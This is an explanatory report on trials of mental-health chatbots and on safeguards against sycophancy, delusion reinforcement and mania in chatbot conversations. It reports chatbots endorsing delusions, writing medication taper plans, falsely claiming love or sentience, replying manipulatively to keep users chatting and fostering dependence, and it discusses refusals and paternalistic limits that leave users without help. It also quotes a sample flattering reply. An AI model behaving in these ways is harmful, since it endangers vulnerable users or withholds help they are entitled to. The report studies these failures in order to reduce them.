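The number of patients a trial needs depends on how much harm chatbots do. Suppose 20% of patients would normally relapse within a year. If a safer chatbot cut that to 10%, a trial with about 200 people in each group would probably detect the difference. If it cut the rate only to 18%, the trial would need about 6,000 in each group.

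## Trials of chatbots as treatment, and the patients they leave out

Researchers have run randomized trials to test whether talking to a chatbot relieves symptoms in people with depression or anxiety. Showing that a chatbot does no harm is much harder, because serious harm is uncommon and researchers often exclude the people most likely to suffer it.

### Why the comparison group matters

Suppose a man joins a study of a therapy chatbot during the worst month of his depression. He scores 16 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and 11 a month later. The chatbot may have helped, but people often sign up when they feel worst and would have improved anyway. He may also feel better because he has finally done something about his illness. Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, tested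 a chatbot on 50 students without a control group, so their study cannot separate these explanations.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list accounts for the improvement people make with time alone. But people on the list know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off seeking other help. A chatbot can therefore do better than a waiting list partly because it gives people hope and something to do. Comparing it with another app or activity removes some of that advantage. For a patient choosing treatment, the most useful comparison is with help they could otherwise have had, such as the nurse hotline in the pilot trial by Chen, Lam and colleagues (*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, 2025).

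### Therabot

In March 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies. They assigned 106 adults to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. All the participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot's developers had further trained its language model on therapy conversations selected by experts.

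Over four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. After another four weeks, when people could still use the chatbot but no longer received daily prompts, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2. A fall of five points is usually enough to matter to a patient. The Therabot group improved by more than that, but only about 3.5 points of the improvement could be due to the chatbot, because the waiting-list group improved too. Anxiety also fell by about 0.8 standard deviations more with Therabot than on the waiting list, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

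These results are encouraging for people who were quite unwell, but they probably overstate the benefit. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and they rated their own symptoms. They had also volunteered for a study of AI, about 60% had a university degree, and about 27% were receiving other treatment.

Trained staff monitored Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The inappropriate replies included medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,100 messages. Even at that low rate, a million people who each sent as many messages to an unsupervised chatbot would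 receive more than 120,000 inappropriate replies that nobody corrected.

### Trials against group therapy, older software and ChatGPT

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports the largest of the recent trials. It assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot platform called Kai.ai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen by about 2.2 points more with the chatbot than in either of the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 21. Depression had fallen by 2 points more with the chatbot than on the waiting list, but HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* notes that the chatbot did no better than group therapy on depression after adjustment.

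The chatbot beat group therapy on anxiety by almost exactly as much as it beat the waiting list, so the group therapy can hardly have reduced anxiety at all. The chatbot may therefore still be worse than an effective treatment. Anat Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai. The trial tested a chatbot backed by human staff. The platform has a support team on call day and night, and its software alerts them to signs of acute distress, according to the university's news release on EurekAlert!.

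Researchers at Woebot Health compared two versions of Woebot for two weeks to find out whether generated text adds anything. In the trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience*, 81 adults used a version with some generated text and 79 used the older, rule-based version. Neither group knew which version it had. There were no serious adverse events. The trial had no group without Woebot, so it could not show whether either version relieves depression.

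In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, which is closer to the choice many people face. With about 60 people in each group, the pilot could detect a large difference in mood but could easily miss a harm that affected one ChatGPT user in 50.

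Other trials focus on getting people to use a treatment. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) studied whether generative AI could do this for CBT. Patients have to do the exercises to benefit from them, but more time in an app doesn't necessarily mean they are getting better.

### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

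The longest of these trials found no benefit. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half could use Rosie, a chatbot that answers health questions, and the other half joined a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.1 points on anxiety and 0.2 on depression, differences that could easily be due to chance.

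Rosie was designed as a health chatbot rather than as therapy, and most of its users had few symptoms of depression when the trial began. Their median PHQ-9 score was 3, so half the participants could have improved by three points at most. The trial is good evidence that giving a health chatbot to women who are mostly well does not noticeably improve their mood a year later, but it can't show whether a therapy chatbot would help a woman with postnatal depression. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot designed for that purpose and reported high satisfaction and some exploratory signs of benefit for stress and mood.

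People who used Rosie more scored 1.6 points higher on anxiety. The researchers did not assign levels of use, so anxious mothers may simply have asked more questions. Users also earned 50 cents for each question, up to $45, so their level of use is a poor guide to how much unpaid users would use Rosie.

### The average effect

Three of these trials measured depression with the same questionnaire, which makes them easier to compare.

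| Chatbot | Symptoms at the start | Compared with | Measured after | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Clinically significant | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| Kai.ai | Self-reported distress | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 2.0 points |
| Rosie | Median score of 3 | Book club | 12 months | 0.2 points (no clear difference) |

The benefit was largest in the shortest trial, which also had the most unwell participants. The chatbots also differed, so three trials are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most.

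*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies of 1,301 people and found that CBT chatbots modestly reduced depression, by 0.40 standard deviations. That is about 2.4 points on the PHQ-9 if a standard deviation is about six points, as it was for changes in the Therabot trial. Results varied a lot between studies. Across eight studies with 1,161 people, the chatbots had no measurable effect on anxiety (0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 lower to 0.09 higher). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, also found consistent short-term improvement in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

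The anxiety results conflict with those for Therabot and Kai.ai. Newer chatbots may be better at treating anxiety, or the two trials may have overstated the benefit by comparing the chatbots with waiting lists. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews often combined different kinds of comparison group, which makes such conflicts hard to resolve.

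How long any benefit lasts is also uncertain. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials by Zhong and colleagues, which found that improvement peaked at about eight weeks and was no longer detectable at three months. But Shoshani's team reports in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026) that students who had used the chatbot were still less anxious than the other groups three months after the programme ended.

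A lower anxiety score after a few weeks could be misleading. A chatbot that only reassured people might lower their scores while they were still using it, and participants could still use Therabot at the eight-week follow-up. A better test would be to take the chatbot away and see whether people could face what they feared. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues similarly argue that symptom scores alone can't show whether people have learned a skill, expect to improve or feel calmer for a while.

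### Who could not take part

The Therabot trial excluded people "currently being treated for active suicidality", bipolar I or II, or active psychosis, according to the registration details reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. This was a sensible precaution in the first trial of an unproven treatment, but it means the trial can't show whether Therabot would recognise a plan as manic or encourage it.

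Some people with bipolar disorder may have taken part anyway. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to the registration details, they qualified through questionnaires. The PHQ-9 covers depression symptoms over the past two weeks, not earlier manic episodes. Someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder could therefore have joined as a patient with depression alone, and the results would not show how they fared.

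The registration lists no rule about recent changes in medication. Researchers often require participants to have been on a stable dose for some weeks, so that they don't mistake the effect of a new drug for the effect of the treatment they are testing. This rule leaves out people who have just started or stopped a drug, who may have the most reason to ask a chatbot about it. Heinz's team could have learned something from such patients if it had tracked their medication.

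A newer Therabot study has similar limits. According to the trial-listing site Power, it is for people with cannabis use disorder who also have depression or anxiety, and it excludes those with current psychosis or a moderate to high suicide risk.

The Rosie trial had much broader entry rules. Participants had to speak English, be at least 14, and be pregnant or have a young baby, and Gallagher mentions no psychiatric exclusions. Some may well have had bipolar disorder, which is especially likely to flare up after childbirth. But the trial did not report mania as an outcome, and a few women with bipolar disorder would have made little difference to the averages.

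None of these trials set out to recruit people with bipolar disorder, so they can't be used to estimate a chatbot's benefits or risks for that group.

### What counts as an adverse event

In clinical research, a serious adverse event usually means death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects in the Kai.ai trial. That is reassuring, but the 336 students assigned to the chatbot are too few to rule out rare events. When nobody in a group has an event, dividing three by the size of the group estimates the highest plausible rate. That rate is about 0.9%, or one person in 110, for the Kai.ai group and 3.7% for the 81 people who used the generative version of Woebot.

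The usual definition can also miss the harm that matters most to someone on long-term medication. Suppose a woman feels so much better after two weeks with a chatbot that she stops taking sertraline without telling anyone. At four weeks her score has improved, so she counts as a success. She relapses in month five, long after the last questionnaire. ANTLER, a trial of stopping antidepressants, could detect relapses like hers because it lasted a year.

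The reported outcomes of the Therabot, Kai.ai and Rosie trials do not include whether people stopped psychiatric medication. Researchers could find out with little extra effort by asking at every assessment whether participants had stopped and who had agreed to the change.

Average scores can also hide individuals who get worse. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot with 28 women, average depression fell slightly among the 15 who used the chatbot. But one of them went from a score of 4 (almost no symptoms) to 12 (moderate depression). Nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed. The researchers noticed her because the group was small, and they checked how much she had affected the result. In a larger trial, she might have gone unnoticed unless the researchers reported how many people in each group had clearly worsened.

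Heinz's team watched for harm more closely than most researchers. Suhas and colleagues cite a review by Gaus and colleagues, which found that only 18% of studies involving patients or other users had a procedure for detecting acute risk such as self-harm, and 16% screened the chatbot's replies for harmful content.

The main Rosie trial also recorded outcomes other than mood. Attendance at postnatal check-ups was about 4% lower in the chatbot group, a difference small enough to be chance, so there was no clear sign that Rosie replaced medical care. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those in the chatbot group reported 40% more pregnancy complications. This could also be chance, or Rosie may have made people more aware of their symptoms. A trial that asked only about depression and anxiety would have missed this difference, which needs checking in another trial.

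### From one kind of chatbot to another

Therabot's results don't show that ChatGPT or Replika is safe for someone with depression. The trial may have gone well because Therabot had specialised training, because staff corrected its mistakes, or because many of the people at highest risk were excluded. Heinz and colleagues themselves wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Shoshani's team sees its own chatbot as an addition to other care or an early step, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

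In the trials, people who confided in Therabot and Kai.ai improved on average. This is evidence against the broader claim that confiding in a generative chatbot inevitably makes depression worse.

Harm from ChatGPT does not show that therapy chatbots are dangerous, especially since many of the reported cases involved a single model, GPT-4o. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, distinguishes supervised therapy tools such as Wysa from "social chatbots", its term for widely available commercial models, and focuses on harm from the latter.

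The distinction between therapeutic and social chatbots is useful, but a therapeutic purpose doesn't guarantee safety. One of the editorial's examples of harm from social chatbots is a chatbot advising a user with an eating disorder to count calories and lose one to two pounds a week. But the news report it cites was about a chatbot made for people with eating disorders.

In a study cited by Suhas and colleagues, general-purpose models outperformed therapy chatbots at correcting biased thinking in 67% of the areas tested. But replies that would be safe in an ordinary chat can disrupt treatment. Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models acknowledged distress almost perfectly, but in the most severe scenarios three of the four scored between 0.22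 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, because they tended to calm the patient, offer false reassurance or add crisis numbers in the middle of the exercise. Other language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth. That trust may have helped the treatment work, but it could also make a wrong answer about medication more persuasive if Therabot were released without staff to correct its mistakes.

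## Design choices that could reduce the risk

A company can change how it trains a chatbot, watch for trouble during a conversation, or bring in another person when something goes wrong. Almost all the evidence on these safeguards concerns what chatbots write, and very little of it shows whether fewer users become ill.

### Training against sycophancy

Sycophancy comes partly from training models on people's ratings of replies. A developer can try to reduce it by asking clinicians to write better replies, marking down answers that endorse a false belief, and training the model on the results.

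In 2025 OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies for three kinds of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and trained GPT-5 to follow them. OpenAI reported these results that October:

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
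| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings deserve the most weight, because the automated test measures how closely GPT-5 follows the guides OpenAI used to train it. But the clinicians worked with OpenAI and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even after a 39% fall, GPT-5 gave about six undesired replies for every ten from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these comparisons, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

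Outside tests also found improvement. In DelusionEval, which uses real conversations, Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in 35.5% of GPT-4o's replies and about 21% of GPT-5.4's. The share of replies that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to under 1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sycophancy rate of the models tested, at 37.6%, but Google has since replaced it. The human raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* had mixed opinions of GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. One wrote that the model seemed to understand its position as a machine, while another saw it redirect a user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence.

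Less flattery doesn't guarantee a safer chatbot, because one that avoids praising a suicidal person can still fail to help them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the least sycophantic in DelusionEval (9.9%), but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where it should have, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Making a chatbot more accurate isn't enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a chatbot that can state only true facts but picks whichever fact best supports the user's belief. Some simulated users still became convinced of something false. Similarly, a chatbot could truthfully tell someone who wants to stop lithium that it can damage the kidneys and that some people stay well without it, but leave out the risk of relapse.

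### Rules for questions about stopping medication

Developers can also write rules for particular subjects into the training guides or the instructions a model receives before each chat. When a user talks about stopping psychiatric medication, a sensible rule would have the chatbot ask which drug they take, why they want to stop and whether they already have. The chatbot should explain the main risks and help them reach a prescriber or pharmacist. It should not praise the decision, dispute the diagnosis or write a personal tapering schedule.

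The rule would need an exception for emergencies such as lithium poisoning. It also has to work late in a conversation, since the Character.AI characters that wrote taper plans for Hengesbach and Winters had given more careful answers at first. A second model could check every reply about medication before the user sees it, though this would add some delay and use more computing power. It could also look for repeated questions, since someone who asks for the fourth time whether to stop their medication may be close to stopping.

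Even so, people with good reasons to stop their medication and a doctor who doesn't listen might turn to a less careful chatbot, so the rule should allow helping them prepare for an appointment.

### Limits on memory and long chats

A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, so a developer might limit how much of the conversation the model receives, or keep unsupported beliefs out of its saved notes. In DelusionEval, every 100 extra messages of history raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or other relational replies by about 6, and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4. These effects remained after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the chatbot had behaved badly earlier in the conversation.

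In December 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which newer Claude models usually failed to change course after taking over real conversations that had already become sycophantic or delusional. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. They did better when they took over conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

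Deleting the history would remove some of these bad influences, but also useful warnings. "I feel amazing and I've hardly slept" is much more worrying if the history includes a bipolar diagnosis. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, two of the five models became safer as they received more of a delusional user's history.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a more selective kind of memory for ChatGPT called "safety summaries", which are notes that carry information about risk from one conversation to another. OpenAI says mental health professionals advised it on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. The feature is meant to detect potentially harmful intent, so it may not cover someone who is cheerful and sleeping three hours a night. For that person, the best memory would keep the diagnosis and sleep pattern but discard the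 chatbot's earlier praise for their plans.

### Detecting a conversation that is getting worse

A monitor can track changes across a user's messages, such as less sleep, more ambitious plans or growing certainty. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a simple design in which the chatbot receives a score for how delusional the user's latest post is and an instruction to respond accordingly. A single score doesn't show whether someone is getting worse, so a monitor for mania would also need to compare each score with earlier ones.

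*OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (THE Journal, September 2025) reported that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress, including when users say they feel invincible after losing sleep. This is one of the few announced safeguards aimed at a sign of mania.

Detection is useful only if the chatbot can change the course of the conversation. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this from SIM-VAIL, the large test with simulated users. The researchers looked for the first reply in each conversation that the automated judge had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, provided another exchange followed. They found 518 suitable conversations with eight chatbots and left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because only two of its conversations qualified.

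The researchers continued each conversation from that point in two versions. One kept the concerning reply. In the other, a language model had rewritten the reply to stay warm and natural without endorsing the harmful belief or plan. The chatbot wrote its own replies after that in both versions, so any later difference came from that one change.

| Chatbot's replies after the rewritten one | Difference in concern score |
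|---|---|
| First | 0.68 points lower |
| Second | 0.74 points lower |
| Third | 0.66 points lower |
| Fourth | 0.63 points lower |
| Fifth | 0.42 points lower |

These figures come from the *Peer Review File*. The benefit seemed to shrink by the fifth reply, but the change was not statistically significant, and the experiment ended there.

The result is encouraging but modest. If the next reply would have scored 7, one correction would lower it to a little over 6, which is still concerning. A real safeguard might do more by correcting every bad reply, but unlike the researchers, it wouldn't already have the scores and would have to recognise each bad reply before the user saw it.

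They also rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply, to make the user sound less certain and more open to help. This affected the chatbot much more than changing its own message did. Dividing each reported test statistic by the square root of the number of conversations gives a standardised effect of about 1.7 for changing the user's message and 0.4 for changing the chatbot's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different replies, but it suggests that these chatbots depended heavily on how the user behaved, and companies can't control what a manic user writes.

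A real person, who hasn't been told to try to make the chatbot fail, might calm down more readily after a careful reply, or might close the app and find a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Does less dangerous help mean more dependence?

The first version of the SIM-VAIL paper warned that reducing one kind of harm could make another worse, for example by "reducing overt harm-enabling behavior at the cost of promoting emotional dependence". The blogger epachesky quotes this example in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* and describes it as something the researchers saw when they tried interventions.

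The evidence is weaker than that, because the first version of the paper tested no interventions. Weilnhammer and colleagues had used principal component analysis, which looks for patterns in how scores vary together. The main pattern, in which most risks rose and fell together, accounted for 62.4% of the variation. A second pattern, which accounted for 8.5%, separated conversations where dependence and reassurance were the main problems from those where the chatbot endorsed harm to others or expressed stigma. The method requires the second pattern to be independent of the first, so some contrast of this kind was almost bound to appear. The final version says only that such a trade-off may happen.

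Results from newer models suggest that companies can reduce both problems. OpenAI reported fewer undesired replies about mania, suicide and emotional reliance after the same update. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 gave far fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o and had a lower rate of relational replies (11.1% compared with 36%). A badly designed fix could still cause the trade-off, for example if a chatbot refused to help with a dangerous plan and then told the user it would always be there for them. Developers should measure dependence whenever they change how a model handles dangerous requests.

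### Slowing or ending a conversation

Taking a break may help during mania because using a chatbot can keep someone awake. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose break prompts and "sleep nudges" when a person uses a chatbot intensively. ChatGPT began showing break reminders in 2025. Such reminders take little work to add and leave the user in control, but they are easy to dismiss. Vecchione and colleagues found that people rarely stopped using a chatbot even when they realised how much they had come to rely on it.

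A stricter option is to limit the length of a conversation. Microsoft did this temporarily in February 2023 after its Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long sessions. According to Morrin, the company had acknowledged that longer chats were more likely to stray from the intended tone. However, a person can get around this kind of limit by opening a new chat.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The gradual reduction gave teenagers some time to adjust, which matters for anyone who depends on a companion. The ban does not protect adults with depression or bipolar disorder.

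Ending a chat abruptly can leave someone alone during a crisis. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so if a person might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. If someone is manic but not suicidal, a chatbot could stop discussing their plans for a new business, explain why, and continue to help with sleep or contacting a doctor.

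Morrin suggests supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending conversations. Researchers could record whether people then went to bed, contacted someone or moved to another chatbot.

### Bringing in another person

The most common safeguard is a message with a crisis line's number. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect possible suicide risk on claude.ai and display a banner with sources of help. In April 2026 Google redesigned Gemini's crisis panel so that users could contact a hotline in one step and the option stayed visible for the rest of the conversation. Such panels help only if the person is willing to contact the service.

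Adults who use ChatGPT can now nominate one person to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The nominee has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

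This is a careful design because the user chooses the contact in advance and a human reviews every alert. But few people are likely to set it up during a crisis. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the feature is hard to find and that someone in distress may struggle to set it up. OpenAI could offer it when people first mention a diagnosis or a past suicide attempt, while they are well enough to decide.

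Trusted Contact also responds only to self-harm. A woman with bipolar disorder might want her sister to know that she had been awake for three nights and was talking about selling her house, but ChatGPT would not alert her sister to that.

Extending human review to mania would be expensive. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.07% of them still showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, reviewers would face 700,000 people a week. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,900 full-time staff. Limiting review to people who ask for it would make the workload far more manageable and solve part of the privacy problem.

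### Limiting human-like claims and pressure to stay

A company can stop its chatbot from claiming to be conscious, declaring love or pleading with users not to leave. Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from people who reported psychological harm and found that every participant's chatbot had claimed romantic feelings or a strong friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Participants often worried that someone would erase their "conscious" chatbot. These claims may not have caused the harm, but a chatbot doesn't need them, and false claims of love or sentience give people a bad reason to keep using it.

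Companies could also stop their chatbots from replying manipulatively when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues showed that such replies keep people chatting. Users would lose little from this change, though it might reduce the companies' revenue.

Warmth is harder to regulate. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately warm chatbots made people sadder when conversations ended, but a cold chatbot could put off someone who has never told anyone they are depressed. OpenAI published an example of how it now wants ChatGPT to reply when someone prefers it to real people. The reply is friendly and says ChatGPT is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier than talking to people, which could help the user reflect but also invites another message. Developers could test whether it would do more good to suggest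 texting a friend and end the reply there.

### A message at 4 a.m.

A man who has told a chatbot about his bipolar disorder writes to it at four in the morning that he feels cured and has stopped taking lithium. He doesn't ask a question. Four possible replies show how safeguards can differ.

A refusal might read, "I can't give advice about medication. Please consult a healthcare professional." This avoids bad advice but gives him no reason to call anyone tonight. He already believes he is well, so he will probably ignore it.

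A hotline message might read, "If you're having thoughts of suicide, help is available," followed by a number. That number could help a user who has stopped taking lithium, because suicide is a real danger after stopping and many crisis lines also help with other mental health emergencies. But if the user feels wonderful, a message that doesn't mention lithium or sleep will seem irrelevant.

An agreeing reply might be, "That's amazing! You know yourself better than anyone, and it takes courage to trust that." This is the most dangerous of the four replies because it reinforces his belief that he is cured and makes stopping lithium sound like an achievement.

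A better reply would be, "I'm glad you're not feeling low, but I'm worried. Feeling cured and being awake at 4 a.m. after stopping lithium can be signs that mania is starting. Please call your mental health team's out-of-hours number now, and ask them about the lithium before you take any more. How much have you slept this week? Have you had any thoughts of hurting yourself? Is there someone who could be with you?"

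This reply is short enough for someone whose thoughts are racing. It acknowledges his mood without agreeing that he is cured, and it tells him whom to call. It leaves the decision about restarting the drug to a clinician, who can find out how long he has been off it and whether it is safe to resume.

If his answers suggest that he has hardly slept for days, is hearing voices, or may hurt himself or someone else, the chatbot should urge him to get emergency help. If he has no out-of-hours number, it can help him find a crisis service. If he says he is fine and wants help with a resignation letter, it can offer to save the idea until he has slept, and to write a text to his brother instead.

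The user may be a nurse on a night shift whose psychiatrist took him off lithium months ago. In that case, two questions would clear up the false alarm and take about a minute of his time.

This example shows why several safeguards have to work together. Without memory, the chatbot might have no record that he has bipolar disorder. Even with that record, a sycophantic chatbot might congratulate him. A filter for suicidal language would not be triggered, and Trusted Contact would not notify his brother.

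### Objections from the people being protected

False alarms can harm users. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers points out that some people who have had psychosis become so afraid of a relapse that they monitor every change in their mood, and that this anxiety can make a relapse more likely. A chatbot that asked about mania after every cheerful message could have a similar effect on someone with bipolar disorder. A chatbot should look for several signs together, such as little sleep, stopped medication and sudden spending, and ask the user about them before it raises an alarm. Morrin also warns that too many interruptions may drive users away.

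Privacy is a serious objection because software has to analyse conversations that people regard as confidential, and staff sometimes read them too. Vecchione and colleagues found that people expected privacy but lacked the legal protection they would have in therapy. A chosen contact can also become a problem, for instance if a partner later turns controlling. It helps to let users remove their contact at any time, as ChatGPT does, and to limit what the alert reveals. Companies should also tell users what they scan for, who may read the conversations and how long they keep them.

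Some safeguards are paternalistic. Adults who have the capacity to decide are generally entitled to stop taking a drug, even when their doctors disagree. A chatbot can't reliably assess capacity, so it should warn and persuade users but not punish them by withholding ordinary help. Delaying a resignation letter until morning is easier to justify than refusing to write one for anyone with bipolar disorder.

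Refusing would also be stigmatising. If people learn that mentioning a diagnosis makes a chatbot treat everything they write as suspect, they will stop mentioning it, and the chatbot will lose the information it most needs. It would be fairer to let people decide, while they are well, how the chatbot should respond if they become unwell. For example, someone could ask it to question big purchases after two nights of little sleep and to suggest calling a particular friend.

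Stricter safeguards can also leave people with nobody to talk to. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". Telling that person to "talk to someone you trust" is poor advice unless the chatbot can also suggest a person or service that will answer. SIM-VAIL recommends firm limits and human help for acute danger, and gentler corrections during the conversation for less urgent problems. This seems right, since most people who write about feeling hopeless or worried do not need an emergency response.

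### What the companies' figures leave out

Company tests are improving, but they still depend on what each company chooses to measure. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time in longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Morrin points out that these were overall scores, so they don't show whether replies got worse as the conversations continued.

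In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public test it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies, which is useful because harmful reassurance and agreement often occur in ordinary conversations. But a public test becomes less informative once developers train their models to do well on it. Outside researchers will need to keep writing new test conversations, and companies could help by giving them access to the apps people actually use.

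### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition may cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Users known to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they make each year. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

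New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring users to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

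Illinois's law restricts therapy rather than companionship. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law would make it hard to offer an unsupervised version of Therabot in Illinois, but it doesn't stop someone from confiding in ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as therapy.

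Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and effective from January 2027, adds a ban on manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, which is closer to the problem De Freitas and colleagues documented. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability, but someone would have to show that the system exploited it, which may be difficult if the chatbot was merely agreeable.

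These laws mainly cover suicide, disclosure, minors and products sold as therapy. None specifically requires a chatbot to recognise mania or respond safely when an adult stops psychiatric medication. A company could comply with the rules in California and New York, including reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human, even if its chatbot congratulated the man who stopped lithium.
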